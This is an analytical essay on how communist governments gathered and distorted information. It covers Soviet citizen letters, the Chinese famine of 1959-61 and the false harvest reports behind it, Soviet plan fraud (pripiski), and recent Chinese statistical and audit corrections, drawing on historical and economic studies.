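A letter could bypass some of these officials. In January 1922, Lenin wrote a note asking the editor of a newspaper for peasants to send him regular digests of its mail, two or three pages at most. He wanted to know how many letters came, what was new in them and what mood the writers were in. *Pravda* published the note in 1924.

According to *Political Communications in the USSR* (White 1983), the Communist Party's Central Committee received about 2 million letters between the party congresses of 1971 and 1976. Its staff sent 93 reviews of these letters to the Politburo and the Secretariat, or about one for every 20,000 letters. A compiler who had to condense that many could easily leave out an unusual warning from a single engineer.

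Newspapers received far more mail. *Pravda*, the main party newspaper, got about half a million letters a year and had 70 people to handle them. For each letter, they filled in a card with a short summary and the writer's sex, apparent age and occupation. A computer sorted the letters by theme and region, and every month the staff wrote seven to ten reviews for the relevant authorities. The government newspaper, *Izvestiya*, sent digests to the Central Committee and the nominal parliament.

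The digests gave officials something that readers did not get. A study of the newspaper in Taganrog, an industrial city in southern Russia, compared the letters it received with those it printed:

| | Share of letters received | Share of letters printed |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly or entirely favorable | 25% | 69% |
| Negative or hostile | 67% | 8% |
| About industry and construction | 14% | 26% |
| About public services and town planning | 20% | 5% |
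| About shops and catering | 12% | 4% |

White found that letters could get a local official punished or a village's water supply restored, but found little evidence that they affected senior leaders, defense or foreign policy.

Writing was also risky, although the law forbade officials to punish critics or to pass a complaint to the person it accused. One man wrote to *Pravda* about irregularities in building a hydroelectric station in Turkmenistan. Soon after the republic's party officials began to investigate, his employer dismissed him, officially at his own request. He was out of work for four months, until *Pravda* took up his case and he got his job back. The people who had dismissed him went unpunished. Soviet commentators admitted that colleagues who watched such cases learned to keep quiet. A worker on a secret project who described a fault to a newspaper's letters department would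 also have been giving away state secrets.

### When complaints fall

Bulgarian party leaders learned to pay attention to the number of complaints as well as their content. Dimitrov (2014), in *What the Party Wanted to Know*, explains that they used complaints to find failing policies, trace corruption and monitor how much people trusted the government. He argues that complaints gave communist rulers the information that other autocrats get from elections. His evidence includes about 2,000 files from the party's opinion-research center that historians had thought lost.

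A fall in letters worried the officials Dimitrov studied because the number of letters depends on both how many people have grievances and what share of them think it worth writing. Suppose that 100,000 people have a grievance and 30 percent of them write, sending 30,000 letters. If the number of aggrieved people doubles but only 10 percent write, the total falls to 20,000. An official who took letters as a count of problems would be pleased by the drop, even though the country had twice as many problems and less trust in the government.

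The Soviet figures show why this signal is hard to interpret. Letters to the Central Committee fell by 27 percent between 1971 and 1972, mostly because 1971 had a party congress, which always brought in more mail. Over the decade they rose, from 2 million in the first half to 3.2 million in the second. On Dimitrov's reasoning, the rise could mean growing trust. But the party had spent those years urging people to write, and some letters merely thanked its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, for his memoirs.

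People also didn't need much faith in the outcome to keep writing. In a survey of readers who had sent complaints or requests for help to the youth newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, only 13 percent were fully satisfied with the result and 63 percent were completely dissatisfied. In the early 1980s, the Central Committee received a great many letters about food shortages, about half of them unsigned. The writers still hoped somebody would read their letters, but many were afraid to give their names. The share of unsigned letters may therefore have been a better measure of trust than the total number of letters. White thinks the letters about shortages probably helped prompt the big food program of May 1982.

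### No Soviet neican

The letters departments were the nearest Soviet equivalent to neican. *Pravda* had accusations against individuals checked locally before forwarding them, and its journalists investigated many letters themselves. For example, when a team of beet growers in Kirgizia complained of low pay, the newspaper's investigators found that the growers often left work early or failed to turn up.

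However, this work usually began with a letter, whereas Xinhua's reporters had standing orders from 1953 to report secretly on the errors of local authorities. Neither White nor the two TASS journalists describe such a duty in the Soviet Union. This does not prove that none existed, because White worked mainly from books that had passed the Soviet censor, and a censor was unlikely to let an author describe a secret bulletin on domestic failures.

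The agency's conduct in the late 1980s is better evidence. When ethnic fighting broke out in Armenia and Azerbaijan, the authorities ordered newspapers to print only TASS's dispatches, which senior officials at party headquarters were writing. According to Merkushev, TASS began sending its own correspondents to the trouble spots only after newspapers defied the order and published fuller accounts from their reporters on the scene.

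## How China's leaders missed the famine of 1959 to 1961

Between 1958 and 1962, China suffered the deadliest famine in recorded history. For most of that time, the government in Beijing kept taking grain from provinces where people were starving, and sold some of it abroad. Hunger should be easy to discover, because every villager knows about it. China's leaders had a secret news bulletin, police reports, party inspectors, a statistics bureau and letters from citizens, and they could travel to the countryside and look.

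The famine grew out of the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to industrialize China rapidly. Officials merged almost all peasant households into communes, and about 41 million workers left farming in a year, many of them to make iron and steel. At party meetings in early 1958, Mao had already pressed Premier Zhou Enlai and the economic planner Chen Yun, who had advised caution, into confessing their mistakes. The cautious leader of Henan province lost his post, and Ke Qingshi, who was enthusiastic, rose to the Politburo.

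### The harvest of 1958

On June 8, 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 metric tons per hectare. By late September, officials in Qinghai were claiming more than four times as much. The highest claimed rice yield rose from about 24 tons per hectare in July to about 450 in September, compared with an average of around seven in China today.

Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, compared the 1958 harvests that 22 provinces reported to Beijing with the real ones. All 22 had exaggerated. These five show the range:

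| Province | Reported (million tons) | Real (million tons) | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 307.8% |
| Yunnan | 17.0 | 5.4 | 214.8% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177.5% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100.4% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13.4% |

The leaders knew that some of the reports were false. In November 1958, Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao a national harvest estimate of 425 million tons, which allowed for local exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real harvest was about 200 million. Like the boss in Prendergast's model of yes-men, Tan could not tell how much to discount the reports. That boss's errors do not all go in the same direction, but Fan and colleagues think wishful thinking kept Mao from discounting the reports enough.

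These figures shaped policy. Beijing had fixed each area's grain deliveries for three years at a time, but in 1958 it began basing them on the expected harvest, so officials who exaggerated owed more grain. Mao and his colleagues also worried about what to do with the reported surplus. Mao proposed planting less, and the area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959.

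### Early warnings

Some bad news reached Beijing. On April 25, 1958, the Central Committee's General Office circulated a summary of telephone reports describing severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. In Anhui, 1.3 million people had no food supplies, and in one county in Gansu, 795 people had died, according to *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein 2013), a review of a collection of archival documents. The summary blamed local officials for failing to find the shortages and sell grain back to the villages in time, but not the harsh political campaign during which those officials had collected the grain.

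Zhou Xun, who edited that collection, describes another case in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (2016). In February 1958, a local official in Luliang county, Yunnan, reported that overworked and underfed laborers were dying at a reservoir site. His superiors denounced him for undermining the Great Leap, and nobody there dared to report the truth again. By mid-August, nearly 24,000 people in the area had died. The provincial committee finally sent Beijing a report, along with some self-criticism. Mao called it "a good report" and said that Yunnan had learned its lesson. Soon afterward, Xie Fuzhi, the Yunnan party secretary whose irrigation projects had led to the deaths, became China's minister of public security. This put him in charge of the police, who were also supposed to report bad news.

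Letters about food crises also reached Beijing. In the first half of February 1959, the Shandong party committee handled 266 of these letters, some sent to it directly and the rest passed down by the Central Committee. Beijing was therefore sending complaints about Shandong back to the officials who governed it.

That spring, Mao worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation and asked the leaders of 15 provinces to deal with the problem promptly. He thought the crisis would last about two months, according to an essay in The Concord Review (2025), a journal of student history papers. Later in April, he received a report that Henan and Hebei had stopped the famine from spreading. Fan and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which a few local officials reported shortages in 1959, Beijing told them to find solutions, and months later they reported success while the hunger was getting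 worse.

### Lushan

When the party's leaders met at Lushan in July 1959, the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a long letter that criticized the Great Leap and the false harvest reports but did not mention famine. Although Peng had raised his criticisms privately with the leader of his own party, Mao purged him and began a new campaign against "rightists". By 1961, the party had found that officials had labeled 3.65 million of their colleagues rightists, 70 percent of them wrongly.

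After Lushan, Beijing could learn almost nothing from a report of a good harvest, because officials were afraid to report a bad one. The 1959 harvest was 15 percent smaller than the previous year's, yet the state took more grain. By Bernstein's figures, it collected a record 39.7 percent of the crop in the 1959–60 season and kept a record 28 percent after selling some back to the countryside.

Officials who had overreported grain now had to find the amount they had claimed. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, county leaders tortured village officials to make them reveal hidden stores, and the village officials then went home and tortured the villagers. One commune secretary announced that any official who refused to take part in the beatings was a rightist.

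### How the other channels failed

The National Bureau of Statistics had no local offices of its own and depended on bureaus that local leaders controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial bureau chiefs to report whatever figures would please their leaders, but to keep the real ones in case Beijing asked for them later. The state had also closed the private grain markets, so leaders could not see the rise in market prices that normally accompanies a food shortage.

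Leaders from Beijing regularly toured the provinces, but local officials staged what the leaders saw. Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui, wrote in his 1994 memoir that officials in Hubei had rice plants dug up from distant fields and replanted along Mao's route to make the crop look enormous. A visit lets leaders bypass the chain of reports only if the hosts cannot prepare for it.

Local officials also blocked letters. A county party secretary in Guizhou told the police to withhold 100 of them, including one to Mao in which a propaganda official described mass starvation. The writer was publicly humiliated and sent to do hard labor. Some villagers in Shizhu walked to other counties to post their complaints.

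The police recorded what was happening. *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (Dikötter 2010) reports that one investigation in Gansu, dated February 25, 1960, listed some 50 cases of cannibalism. But when police elsewhere told their local party boss about cannibalism, he accused them of undermining the Great Leap. The same party secretaries could block the police, the post office and the statistics bureau.

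Xinhua's secret bulletin, *Neibu Cankao*, had reported hunger before the worst years. Yongyi Song, who helped compile a database of nearly 7,000 documents from the period, found that the bulletin and other classified party papers described dozens of large incidents of famine deaths between 1955 and 1958. Luliang was one of them, according to Song's preface, published with Hu Jiwei's *Foreword*. Schoenhals found that Mao said he read the bulletin every day, however busy he was. But in February 1959, as the letters about hunger were arriving in Shandong, Mao warned provincial leaders not to rely on it.

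A Xinhua reporter was stationed in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where about a million people, or roughly one in seven, died of hunger and violence. From a bus he saw corpses in roadside ditches, and he learned that a third of the people in some areas had died. But he had watched officials ruin people who told the truth. "How could I dare to write an internal reference report?" he later asked a colleague, in an interview quoted in Facts and Details' *Xinyang Incident*.

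Xinyang's leaders hid the deaths and kept refugees from leaving. According to O'Neill's *'Xinyang was not the only place'*, the party's Central Supervision Committee sent two department chiefs to investigate in February 1960, and in May they concluded that 700,000 people had died. In most accounts, Mao learned about Xinyang only in late October. Either officials in Beijing withheld the figure from Mao for five months, or he heard it and did little. In both cases the failure would be the top leadership's, since the inspectors had done their job by May.

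### Relief

The October report shocked Mao, but he blamed "bad people" who had taken power locally. He sent senior colleagues to the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. In the spring of 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent weeks in his home district in Hunan. He had supported the Great Leap, but what he saw turned him against it.

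In 1961, the government reduced grain collection, began sending millions of workers back to their villages and imported 5.8 million tons of grain. Fan and colleagues estimate that famine deaths fell from 10.1 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1961, even though the countryside kept less grain per person in 1961 than in any of the three previous years. This suggests that earlier relief would have saved millions of people.

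### Following the grain

Fan and colleagues inferred what Mao and provincial governors knew in 1959 from what each level of government did with grain, since their knowledge can't be observed directly. Beijing decided how much grain moved between provinces. From 1958, each province decided how much of the grain it had collected to sell back to hungry villages. If Beijing knew about a famine, it should have taken less grain from the worst-hit provinces, and provincial leaders who knew should have sold more back.

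The economists used data on Chinese provinces from 1954 to 1966 and estimated an equation of this form:

*y*<sub>it</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub> + *c*<sub>t</sub> + *b*<sub>t</sub>*F*<sub>it</sub> + controls

Here *y* is the grain that province *i* sent out, or sold back, in year *t*, compared with its average for 1955 to 1957. *F* measures how severe the famine was, and *a* and *c* absorb lasting differences between provinces and nationwide changes from year to year. The controls include population and rainfall. The number of interest is *b*, the response to famine in each year. When the economists measured famine by the fall in the harvest, each ton of lost grain went with these changes, in tons:

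| Year | Grain sent out of the province (Beijing's decision) | Grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −0.28 | +0.22 |
| 1956 | −0.29 | +0.26 |
| 1958 | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.13 |
| 1959 | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.15 |
| 1960 | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.11 |
| 1961 | −0.12 | +0.05 |

After the floods of 1954 and 1956, Beijing took much less grain from provinces that had lost their crops. It made no such adjustment in 1959 and 1960, while the provinces were already sending grain back to their villages. Beijing did not respond again until 1961. The economists found much the same timing when they repeated the test with death rates, with the number of surviving people born in each year, and with child deaths from a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women. Grain stocks also fell most in the worst-hit provinces, which fits a later remark by Li Xiannian, the vice premier for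 economic planning, that local officials often drew on the granaries without telling Beijing.

China's net grain exports rose from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 4.2 million in 1959, the highest of any year in the data. They were still 2.7 million tons in 1960. At about 200 kilograms per person, the 1959 exports would have fed some 21 million people for a year. State granaries held another 16.5 million tons in 1960.

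This is good evidence that provincial leaders knew about the hunger in 1959 and that Beijing did not act on it. The claim that Beijing did not know rests on the economists' assumption that it would have helped if it had known. If Mao knew and decided to press on, the grain would have moved the same way. The response to the floods only partly supports the assumption that Beijing would have helped, because a leader can admit to a flood more easily than to the failure of his own campaign.

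In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2010) offer an explanation that does not depend on anyone lying. They calculate that food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed to survive, but find that regions that grew more food per person had higher death rates. They argue that a planning system slow to collect and use new information would produce this pattern, because it would keep demanding large deliveries from areas that had usually produced a surplus. Fan and colleagues reply that the same system had adjusted quickly in 1954 and 1956. Slow planning and false reporting are compatible explanations, since a slow system does more harm when its information is false.

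### Whether the leaders wanted to know

Dikötter argues that Mao received many reports from the countryside and "knew about the horror", yet demanded more grain. His most striking evidence is the minutes of a secret meeting in Shanghai in March 1959, at which Mao said that when food ran short, it was better to let half the people die so that the rest could eat. Zhou Xun also concludes from the archives that the leadership knew how much people were suffering and carried on. The journalist Yang Jisheng, whose book *Tombstone* (2008) is the best-known Chinese account, blames both Mao and the whole political system, because the system rewarded officials for lying to their superiors.

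Bernstein thinks the Shanghai remark was hyperbole, of the kind Mao also used about nuclear war. He points out that Mao had expressed real concern about 40,000 deaths in Yunnan in October 1958 and worried about the 25.2 million hungry people soon after the Shanghai meeting. Even so, subordinates may have taken the remark as permission.

Ó Gráda's *Great Leap into Famine* (2011), a critical review of Dikötter's book, argues that the leaders discovered the scale of the disaster late. He notes that the news from Xinyang visibly shook Mao, and that Liu had to visit his own village to learn how bad things were. He calls this "culpable ignorance" and distinguishes it from knowingly starving millions of people.

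The evidence best fits the account in Bernstein's earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006). In late 1958, Mao condemned the overwork that was killing peasants and recognized that fear of the "rightist" label was a major cause. After Lushan, he revived both the policies and the fear. Mao probably did not know how many people were dying in the winter of 1959, but he had known a year earlier that such policies killed peasants, and he had since punished people for saying so.

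Mao shared responsibility for the famine with others. In 1960 the death rate was 68.6 per 1,000 in Anhui and 54 in Sichuan but 12.3 in Shaanxi, although all three provinces answered to the same leaders in Beijing. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, used county records to find that the central leadership's zeal added significantly to the death toll, but was not persuaded that responsibility lay squarely with Mao and the party leadership.

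### How many people died

Most specialist estimates of the death toll fall between about 17 million and 33 million. Four studies from the 1980s, based on newly released census and survey data, put it at 27 to 30 million. Yang's figure is 36 million, and Dikötter's is at least 45 million.

The estimates differ partly because the records are poor. According to Garnaut's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014), official death rates missed more than a third of the deaths between the 1953 and 1964 censuses, so researchers have to decide how many to add. Fan and colleagues' yearly figures, which come from official data, add up to only about 17 million and are probably too low. Local officials also falsified records. One county in Anhui reported 68,000 deaths in 1960 when more than 85,000 people had died, and villages in Xinyang overstated their living population by more than 140,000, probably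 to get bigger rations.

Estimates of the death toll also differ because researchers disagree about how many people would have died without the famine. In a population of about 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate by 5 per 1,000 lowers a four-year estimate of famine deaths by 13 million. Ó Gráda considers Dikötter's normal rate of 10 per 1,000 implausibly low. Dikötter also raised another scholar's estimate of 32.5 million by about half, because party archives recorded more deaths than the published local histories.

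At the other extreme, the mathematician Sun Jingxian claimed in 2013 that fewer than 2.5 million people had died. He argued that the other people counted as dead had only dropped off household registers when they moved. Garnaut replies that Sun ignored the censuses and fertility surveys. Even a writer on Sun's side of the debate pointed out that China had fewer people over 65 in 1964 than in 1953.

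### Would a free press have prevented it?

The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He reasons that newspapers and opposition parties spread news of hunger early, and that governments facing elections and public criticism have a strong reason to act on it. Sen contrasts China with India, which has had no famine on this scale since independence in 1947. He also quotes Mao, who told a party conference in 1962 that without democracy, leaders could not understand what was happening below them.

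Critics reply that a free press is not always enough. Ireland had newspapers and members of Parliament in the 1840s, and about a million people died in its famine. Sen answers that the government in London did not depend on Irish voters. A press is also better at exposing a sudden disaster than everyday hunger. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's normal death rate was enough above China's to cause more deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine had.

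A government can send relief without a free press, as Beijing did after the floods of 1954 and 1956. Poverty also contributed to the death toll. By one measure, China in 1957 had the lowest income per person of 69 countries, and Ó Gráda thinks the Great Leap would have killed far fewer people in a country twice as rich.

Free newspapers also need access to the places they report on. *Time* magazine repeatedly reported bad weather in China during these years, and even the China experts at the British embassy did not know what was going on. Chinese journalists had better access, but their newspapers printed the false harvest reports. Hu, then a senior editor at *People's Daily*, accompanied Liu in Hunan in 1961 and heard him tell journalists that the country would have been better off with no newspapers at all during the Great Leap.

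## False production and growth figures

The officials who reported nonexistent grain in 1958 were committing a fraud so familiar in the Soviet Union that Russian had a word for it. *Pripiski*, or "add-ons", were output that a manager reported but had not produced, such as tanks, potatoes and truck journeys. Because the state plan had the force of law, courts could jail managers for *pripiski*, but few managers were ever tried.

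### Paying people for a number

The Soviet state gave every factory and farm a plan, or output quota, and judged managers mainly by whether they met it. As the economic historian Mark Harrison explains in *Forging Success* (2010), a factory director who fell one percentage point short of the plan in a month lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary. Repeated failure could also damage the director's career.

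Planners relied on each factory's manager to report its output, and the manager's pay depended on the same figure. The figure was least reliable when the factory was in trouble.

In Harrison's account, a manager can meet a quota by producing goods, deceiving the planners, or both. Each method takes effort and gets harder the more the manager relies on it, so the easiest way to meet the quota is usually a mixture. If planners raise the quota, the manager produces more and lies more. If supplies fail to arrive, the manager produces less and lies to make up the difference.

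Managers seem to have chosen their false figures carefully. In the 16 cases Harrison found where party investigators recorded the false figure, it was never below 100 percent of the plan, and the median was 100.9. A bigger claim could have earned a bigger bonus, but planners would probably have raised the next quota to match.

Private companies have a milder form of this problem. In a 2009 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, 6.6 percent of companies that paid their senior executives no performance bonus had experienced accounting fraud in the previous year. Among companies where more than half of executive pay depended on performance, 15.5 percent had. This pattern fits the idea that rewarding people for a reported figure makes that figure less reliable, though companies that pay large bonuses may differ in other ways.

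### Why customers and party leaders joined in

False output figures should be discovered quickly, because buyers are waiting for the goods. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of a steelworks that reports 100 tons and delivers 70. The buyer is 30 tons short and can't fully supply its own customers, so all of them have a reason to complain.

Soviet buyers often signed for the missing goods anyway. They could not easily switch suppliers, and a supplier they reported might treat them even worse the next month. The buyer therefore signed for the 30 tons and hoped to get them later. Local party leaders had their own reason to help, because Moscow judged them by whether the factories and farms in their area fulfilled the plan.

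Tank factory no. 255, in the Urals city of Chelyabinsk, shows how such a scheme developed. On August 31, 1943, the factory told Moscow that it had completed its August plan, but it did not finish until September 15. That left half a month for the September plan, and on September 30 the factory still had 44 percent of that plan to produce.

The provincial party secretary told the director to catch up by October 5, and the party organization did not report the shortfall. On October 2, the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 percent of the September plan, which it did not complete until October 15. Because it had already counted its output from the first half of October toward the September plan, it reported none for that period.

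On October 6, the minister for the tank industry congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew that the factory had not earned the prize and began to grumble, which is probably how the fraud came to light. Harrison's account gives no sign that the sudden drop from 100.3 percent to nothing made anyone in Moscow suspicious.

A farm and the state office that bought its crops could fake a whole sale. In November 1960, Ukraine's government allowed farms to meet their potato quotas with certificates promising delivery in the spring. Farms in the Ovruch district "sold" the state purchasing office 2,000 tons this way at 340 rubles a ton, and received 680,000 rubles. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms had to pay the office the retail price of 700 rubles a ton, or 1.4 million rubles in all. On paper, the farms had met their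 quota and the office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the expected profit, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the cities of eastern Ukraine had gone without the potatoes.

### The Soviet case files

Until the Soviet archives opened, most evidence about *pripiski* came from emigrants and the censored press. Emigrants generally said that small lies were everywhere and big ones were rare because they were dangerous. Harrison checked this against two sets of secret records: 59 trial summaries from a campaign against *pripiski* in 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that the Party Control Commission, which investigated party members, considered proven.

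| | Trials | Party investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 59 | 88 |
| People accused | 163 | 454 |
| Average fraud, as a share of the plan | 25% (10 cases) | 22% (29 cases) |
| Average loss to the state, in rubles | 124,200 (29 cases) | 1,675,000 (46 cases) |
| Median loss to the state, in rubles | 20,000 | 329,000 |
| Average private gain, in rubles | 79,900 (20 cases) | 171,400 (11 cases) |

These were large frauds in a country where the average monthly wage was about 570 rubles in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961. But the averages are less reliable than they look, because about half of the files give no figure for the loss, most do not give the fraud's share of the plan, and a few huge cases raise the average losses. Officials also chose which cases to summarize or investigate, and may have preferred serious ones.

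In the biggest party investigation, 76 officials knew about the fraud, but each of them stood to lose something if it came out. Many witnesses help an inspector only if some of them would gain by talking, or at least would not suffer for it.

Most small frauds never reached Moscow. Harrison roughly estimated how many there were by borrowing a ratio from surveys of scientists, in which 17 times as many admit to minor misconduct as to faking data. Suppose that Soviet managers were similar, that one recorded case in 20 was minor, and that a third of major frauds were recorded. Then for every 19 major frauds on file, there would have been 57 in reality, along with 969 minor ones, only one of them on file. The inputs are guesses, but even quite different guesses would imply that most frauds went unrecorded.

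Punishment was usually mild, with short bursts of severity. During the campaign that began in 1946, courts convicted 242 of the first 249 defendants and sentenced four people to death. By the following June, Russia's justice minister was asking permission to stop sending monthly reports because there were so few new cases. In the party investigations, four out of five cases ended with a transfer to another job or something milder, and penalties had no measurable relation to the size of the fraud.

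Harrison's explanation is that experienced managers were scarce and the plans were often impossible. Superiors could not easily tell a crook from a loyal manager who had broken the rules to get the job done. If a target was unrealistic, a false report also meant that no one had to tell the leadership.

### Ryazan's meat and Uzbekistan's cotton

In the late 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted his country to eat as much meat per person as the United States by 1965. Meat deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Alexei Larionov, party leader of the rural province of Ryazan, southeast of Moscow, promised to triple his province's deliveries in one year. Khrushchev praised him in public, and other provinces made similar promises.

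Reported deliveries soared at first. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses, and officials counted future deliveries as already made. They also counted the same meat more than once as it circulated between provinces. This double counting depended on finding meat to buy elsewhere, so it got harder as more provinces tried it.

By late 1960, Ryazan's collective farms expected to earn 491 million rubles that year but needed 1,040 million to cover their costs and debts. Many farms could not pay their workers, who stopped coming. Larionov shot himself. The scandal became public in January 1961, and other regional leaders lost their posts. Leonid Brezhnev later called the affair "a shameful business" in notes for the speech that helped remove Khrushchev from power in October 1964.

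In a report on its work in 1961, the Party Control Commission admitted that it had "received warning signs" of *pripiski* and deception in agriculture but had not given them enough attention or put together the documents it already had. It also had not told the Central Committee. The commission was receiving more than 10,000 petitions a year on every kind of subject, so overwork may explain part of this. But the meat campaign was Khrushchev's own project, and investigators had little to gain by announcing that officials in its star province were lying.

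The fraud may have limited the damage. Harrison points out that if Larionov had cheated less and slaughtered more animals, the province would have had even fewer left.

The Uzbek cotton affair lasted much longer. Sharof Rashidov, who led Uzbekistan's Communist Party from 1959 until his death in 1983, kept promising Moscow bigger harvests. Farms reported cotton they had not grown, and processing plants issued receipts for it. Managers of textile mills elsewhere in the Soviet Union took bribes to sign for freight cars that arrived partly or completely empty. By the usual estimates, the state paid for hundreds of thousands of tons of nonexistent cotton a year.

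Moscow began a serious investigation only around the time of Brezhnev's death in 1982. Thousands of Uzbek officials lost their jobs, and a court convicted Brezhnev's son-in-law, Yuri Churbanov, of taking bribes. Churbanov had been first deputy minister of the interior, the ministry whose police were responsible for investigating such crimes. Critics later accused the investigators of forcing confessions, which makes the exact scale of the fraud hard to establish.

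### How China corrects local growth figures

In 1956 the economist Alec Nove argued that fraud of this kind would not distort Soviet growth figures if its level stayed constant. If output rises from 100 to 105 and officials always add 10 percent, they will report a rise from 110 to 115.5, which is still 5 percent. But if they add 12 percent in the second year, they will report 117.6, and growth will appear to be 6.9 percent. Harrison's cases do not support the assumption of a constant level, since they came in waves that peaked during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and the frauds were larger in the years when there were more of them.

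China's National Bureau of Statistics faces the same problem when it calculates gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces. As during the famine, it depends on local bureaus whose budgets and promotions are controlled by local governments, which get credit for growth and investment. The national bureau therefore goes back to individual firms' survey returns rather than just adding up the provincial totals, and compares the returns with economic censuses and records of land sales, vehicle registrations, financial transactions and foreign trade.

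Hsieh, Song and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, measured these corrections by comparing the sum of provincial GDP with the national figure. In the mid-1990s, the provinces' total was 4 to 6 percent below the national figure. After 2003 it was above it, and from 2006 the excess settled at about 5 percent. All of this excess came from industry. In 2007, large industrial firms reported more output than the bureau estimated for all industry, including small firms, so the bureau must have known that many returns were inflated.

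To find out whether the corrections were big enough, the economists used value-added tax, which firms pay on the value they add to their materials. They compared its growth in the bureau's data with the growth in what the tax authorities collected. The two matched fairly well until 2007 or 2008 and then diverged. Local exaggeration had increased, but the correction had stayed about the same. Their main estimate is that growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official rate. Over six years, that would make the economy roughly a tenth smaller than the official figures imply.

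A second test produced a similar result. The economists measured how local GDP before 2008 was related to indicators that local officials would find harder to fake, such as electricity use, rail freight and the brightness of city lights in satellite images. They then used these relationships to estimate GDP in later years, assuming that the relationships stayed much the same. If China was moving toward services that need less electricity and freight, the method could underestimate growth.

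Other economists have reached different conclusions. *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) also used satellite images of lights, but to decide how much weight to give other economic indicators, and found that true growth may have been higher than the official rate. *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, 2021) checked Chinese data against other countries' records of their exports to China. It found that Chinese statistics had generally become better at tracking the economy's ups and downs, although GDP growth had been suspiciously smooth since 2013.

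The last of these results is compatible with Hsieh and colleagues' estimate, because figures can rise and fall at the right times and still be too high on average. Clark and his coauthors' results do conflict with the estimate. Firm-level data would help settle the disagreement, but the bureau restricted researchers' access to its industrial survey for the years after 2007, just when Hsieh and colleagues think the corrections began to fail. The bureau has since taken over the calculation of provincial GDP, and its plan for 2026 to 2030 keeps that arrangement, according to Wang (2026), in *Five-Year Plan for Statistical Reform Released*. This removes one opportunity for provincial leaders to inflate the total, but they could still inflate what firms report.

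### The same frauds, year after year

China's National Audit Office checks how governments and state bodies handle public money and reports to the national legislature each June. Trivium China's *Cooking the books* (2026) describes the office's 2026 report, which found that 21 provinces and municipalities had inflated their revenue by a combined 60 billion yuan the year before. They transferred money to public agencies and state companies, which paid it back as taxes or fees. Revenue growth counts in officials' performance reviews, and counties may also have to hit revenue targets before they receive subsidies.

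In the southern city of Nanning alone, a scheme of this kind involving fake land fees inflated revenue by 2.83 billion yuan in 2024, according to Caixin's *Nanning Inflated Fiscal Revenue by $417 Million Through Land-Fee Scheme* (2026). These cases also complicate the tax test of GDP, because if local governments were already faking some tax revenue before 2016, actual growth may have been even lower than Hsieh and colleagues estimated.

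The audit also found false forecasts and false debt records. Seventeen counties had exaggerated the future income of projects so that they could fund them with 12.2 billion yuan of special bonds. Of the local government investment companies that auditors examined, 6 percent had got off an official list of heavy debtors without clearing their debts. Some had borrowed from one lender to repay another, and some had deleted entries from the debt-monitoring system.

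In 2017, auditors had already found 10 city and county governments that had inflated their revenue by 1.5 billion yuan, as Tang reported in *Chinese local governments accused of faking economic data*. They found inflated revenue again in 2023, according to Caixin's *Local Chinese Governments Add Billions to Multitrillion-Dollar Hidden-Debt Problem* (2023). The much larger total in 2026 does not prove that the fraud has grown, since the auditors may have looked in more places.

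The statistics bureau runs its own inspections. Ji reported in the South China Morning Post that two earlier rounds covered 19 of the 31 provinces and nine central government departments, and found fraud in various cities. In November 2026, inspectors gave their findings to the national securities regulator, which has three months to report on its corrections. The summary in TMTPost's *Statistical Inspection Team Gives Feedback to the Securities Regulator* (2026) mentions weak quality control and neglected legal duties but gives no example of a wrong number.

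Xinhua's *Three Typical Problems of Formalism* (2026), an official notice from November 6, describes what party investigators found in Suning county, Hebei. The county met its target for attracting investment from other provinces by telling local firms to take on outside shareholders just before each assessment. Some of these investors put in only 1,000 yuan for a stake of 0.02 percent, and the county counted 17 such deals as investment projects. In nearby Qing county, officials had online retailers exaggerate their sales and made up financial records to match. City officials had set the targets, ranked the counties often, and never checked the results.

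The same notice covers the postal service in Heilongjiang, where managers ranked branches every month and sometimes every day. The branches gave customers hidden discounts on international parcels but recorded the full price, which created 87.7 million yuan of false revenue. Soviet factory directors also falsified their figures under similar pressure.

These reports are good evidence that Beijing detects fraud. It knows which tricks local officials use, can often name the county, and publishes some of what it finds. This supports Dimitrov's view that communist leaders are less ignorant than outsiders assume. But leaders can know that fraud is common without knowing which figures are true. Trivium's analysts think the auditors probably checked only a sample of China's roughly 3,000 counties and districts, so the 17 they caught exaggerating project income are likely a small part of the total.

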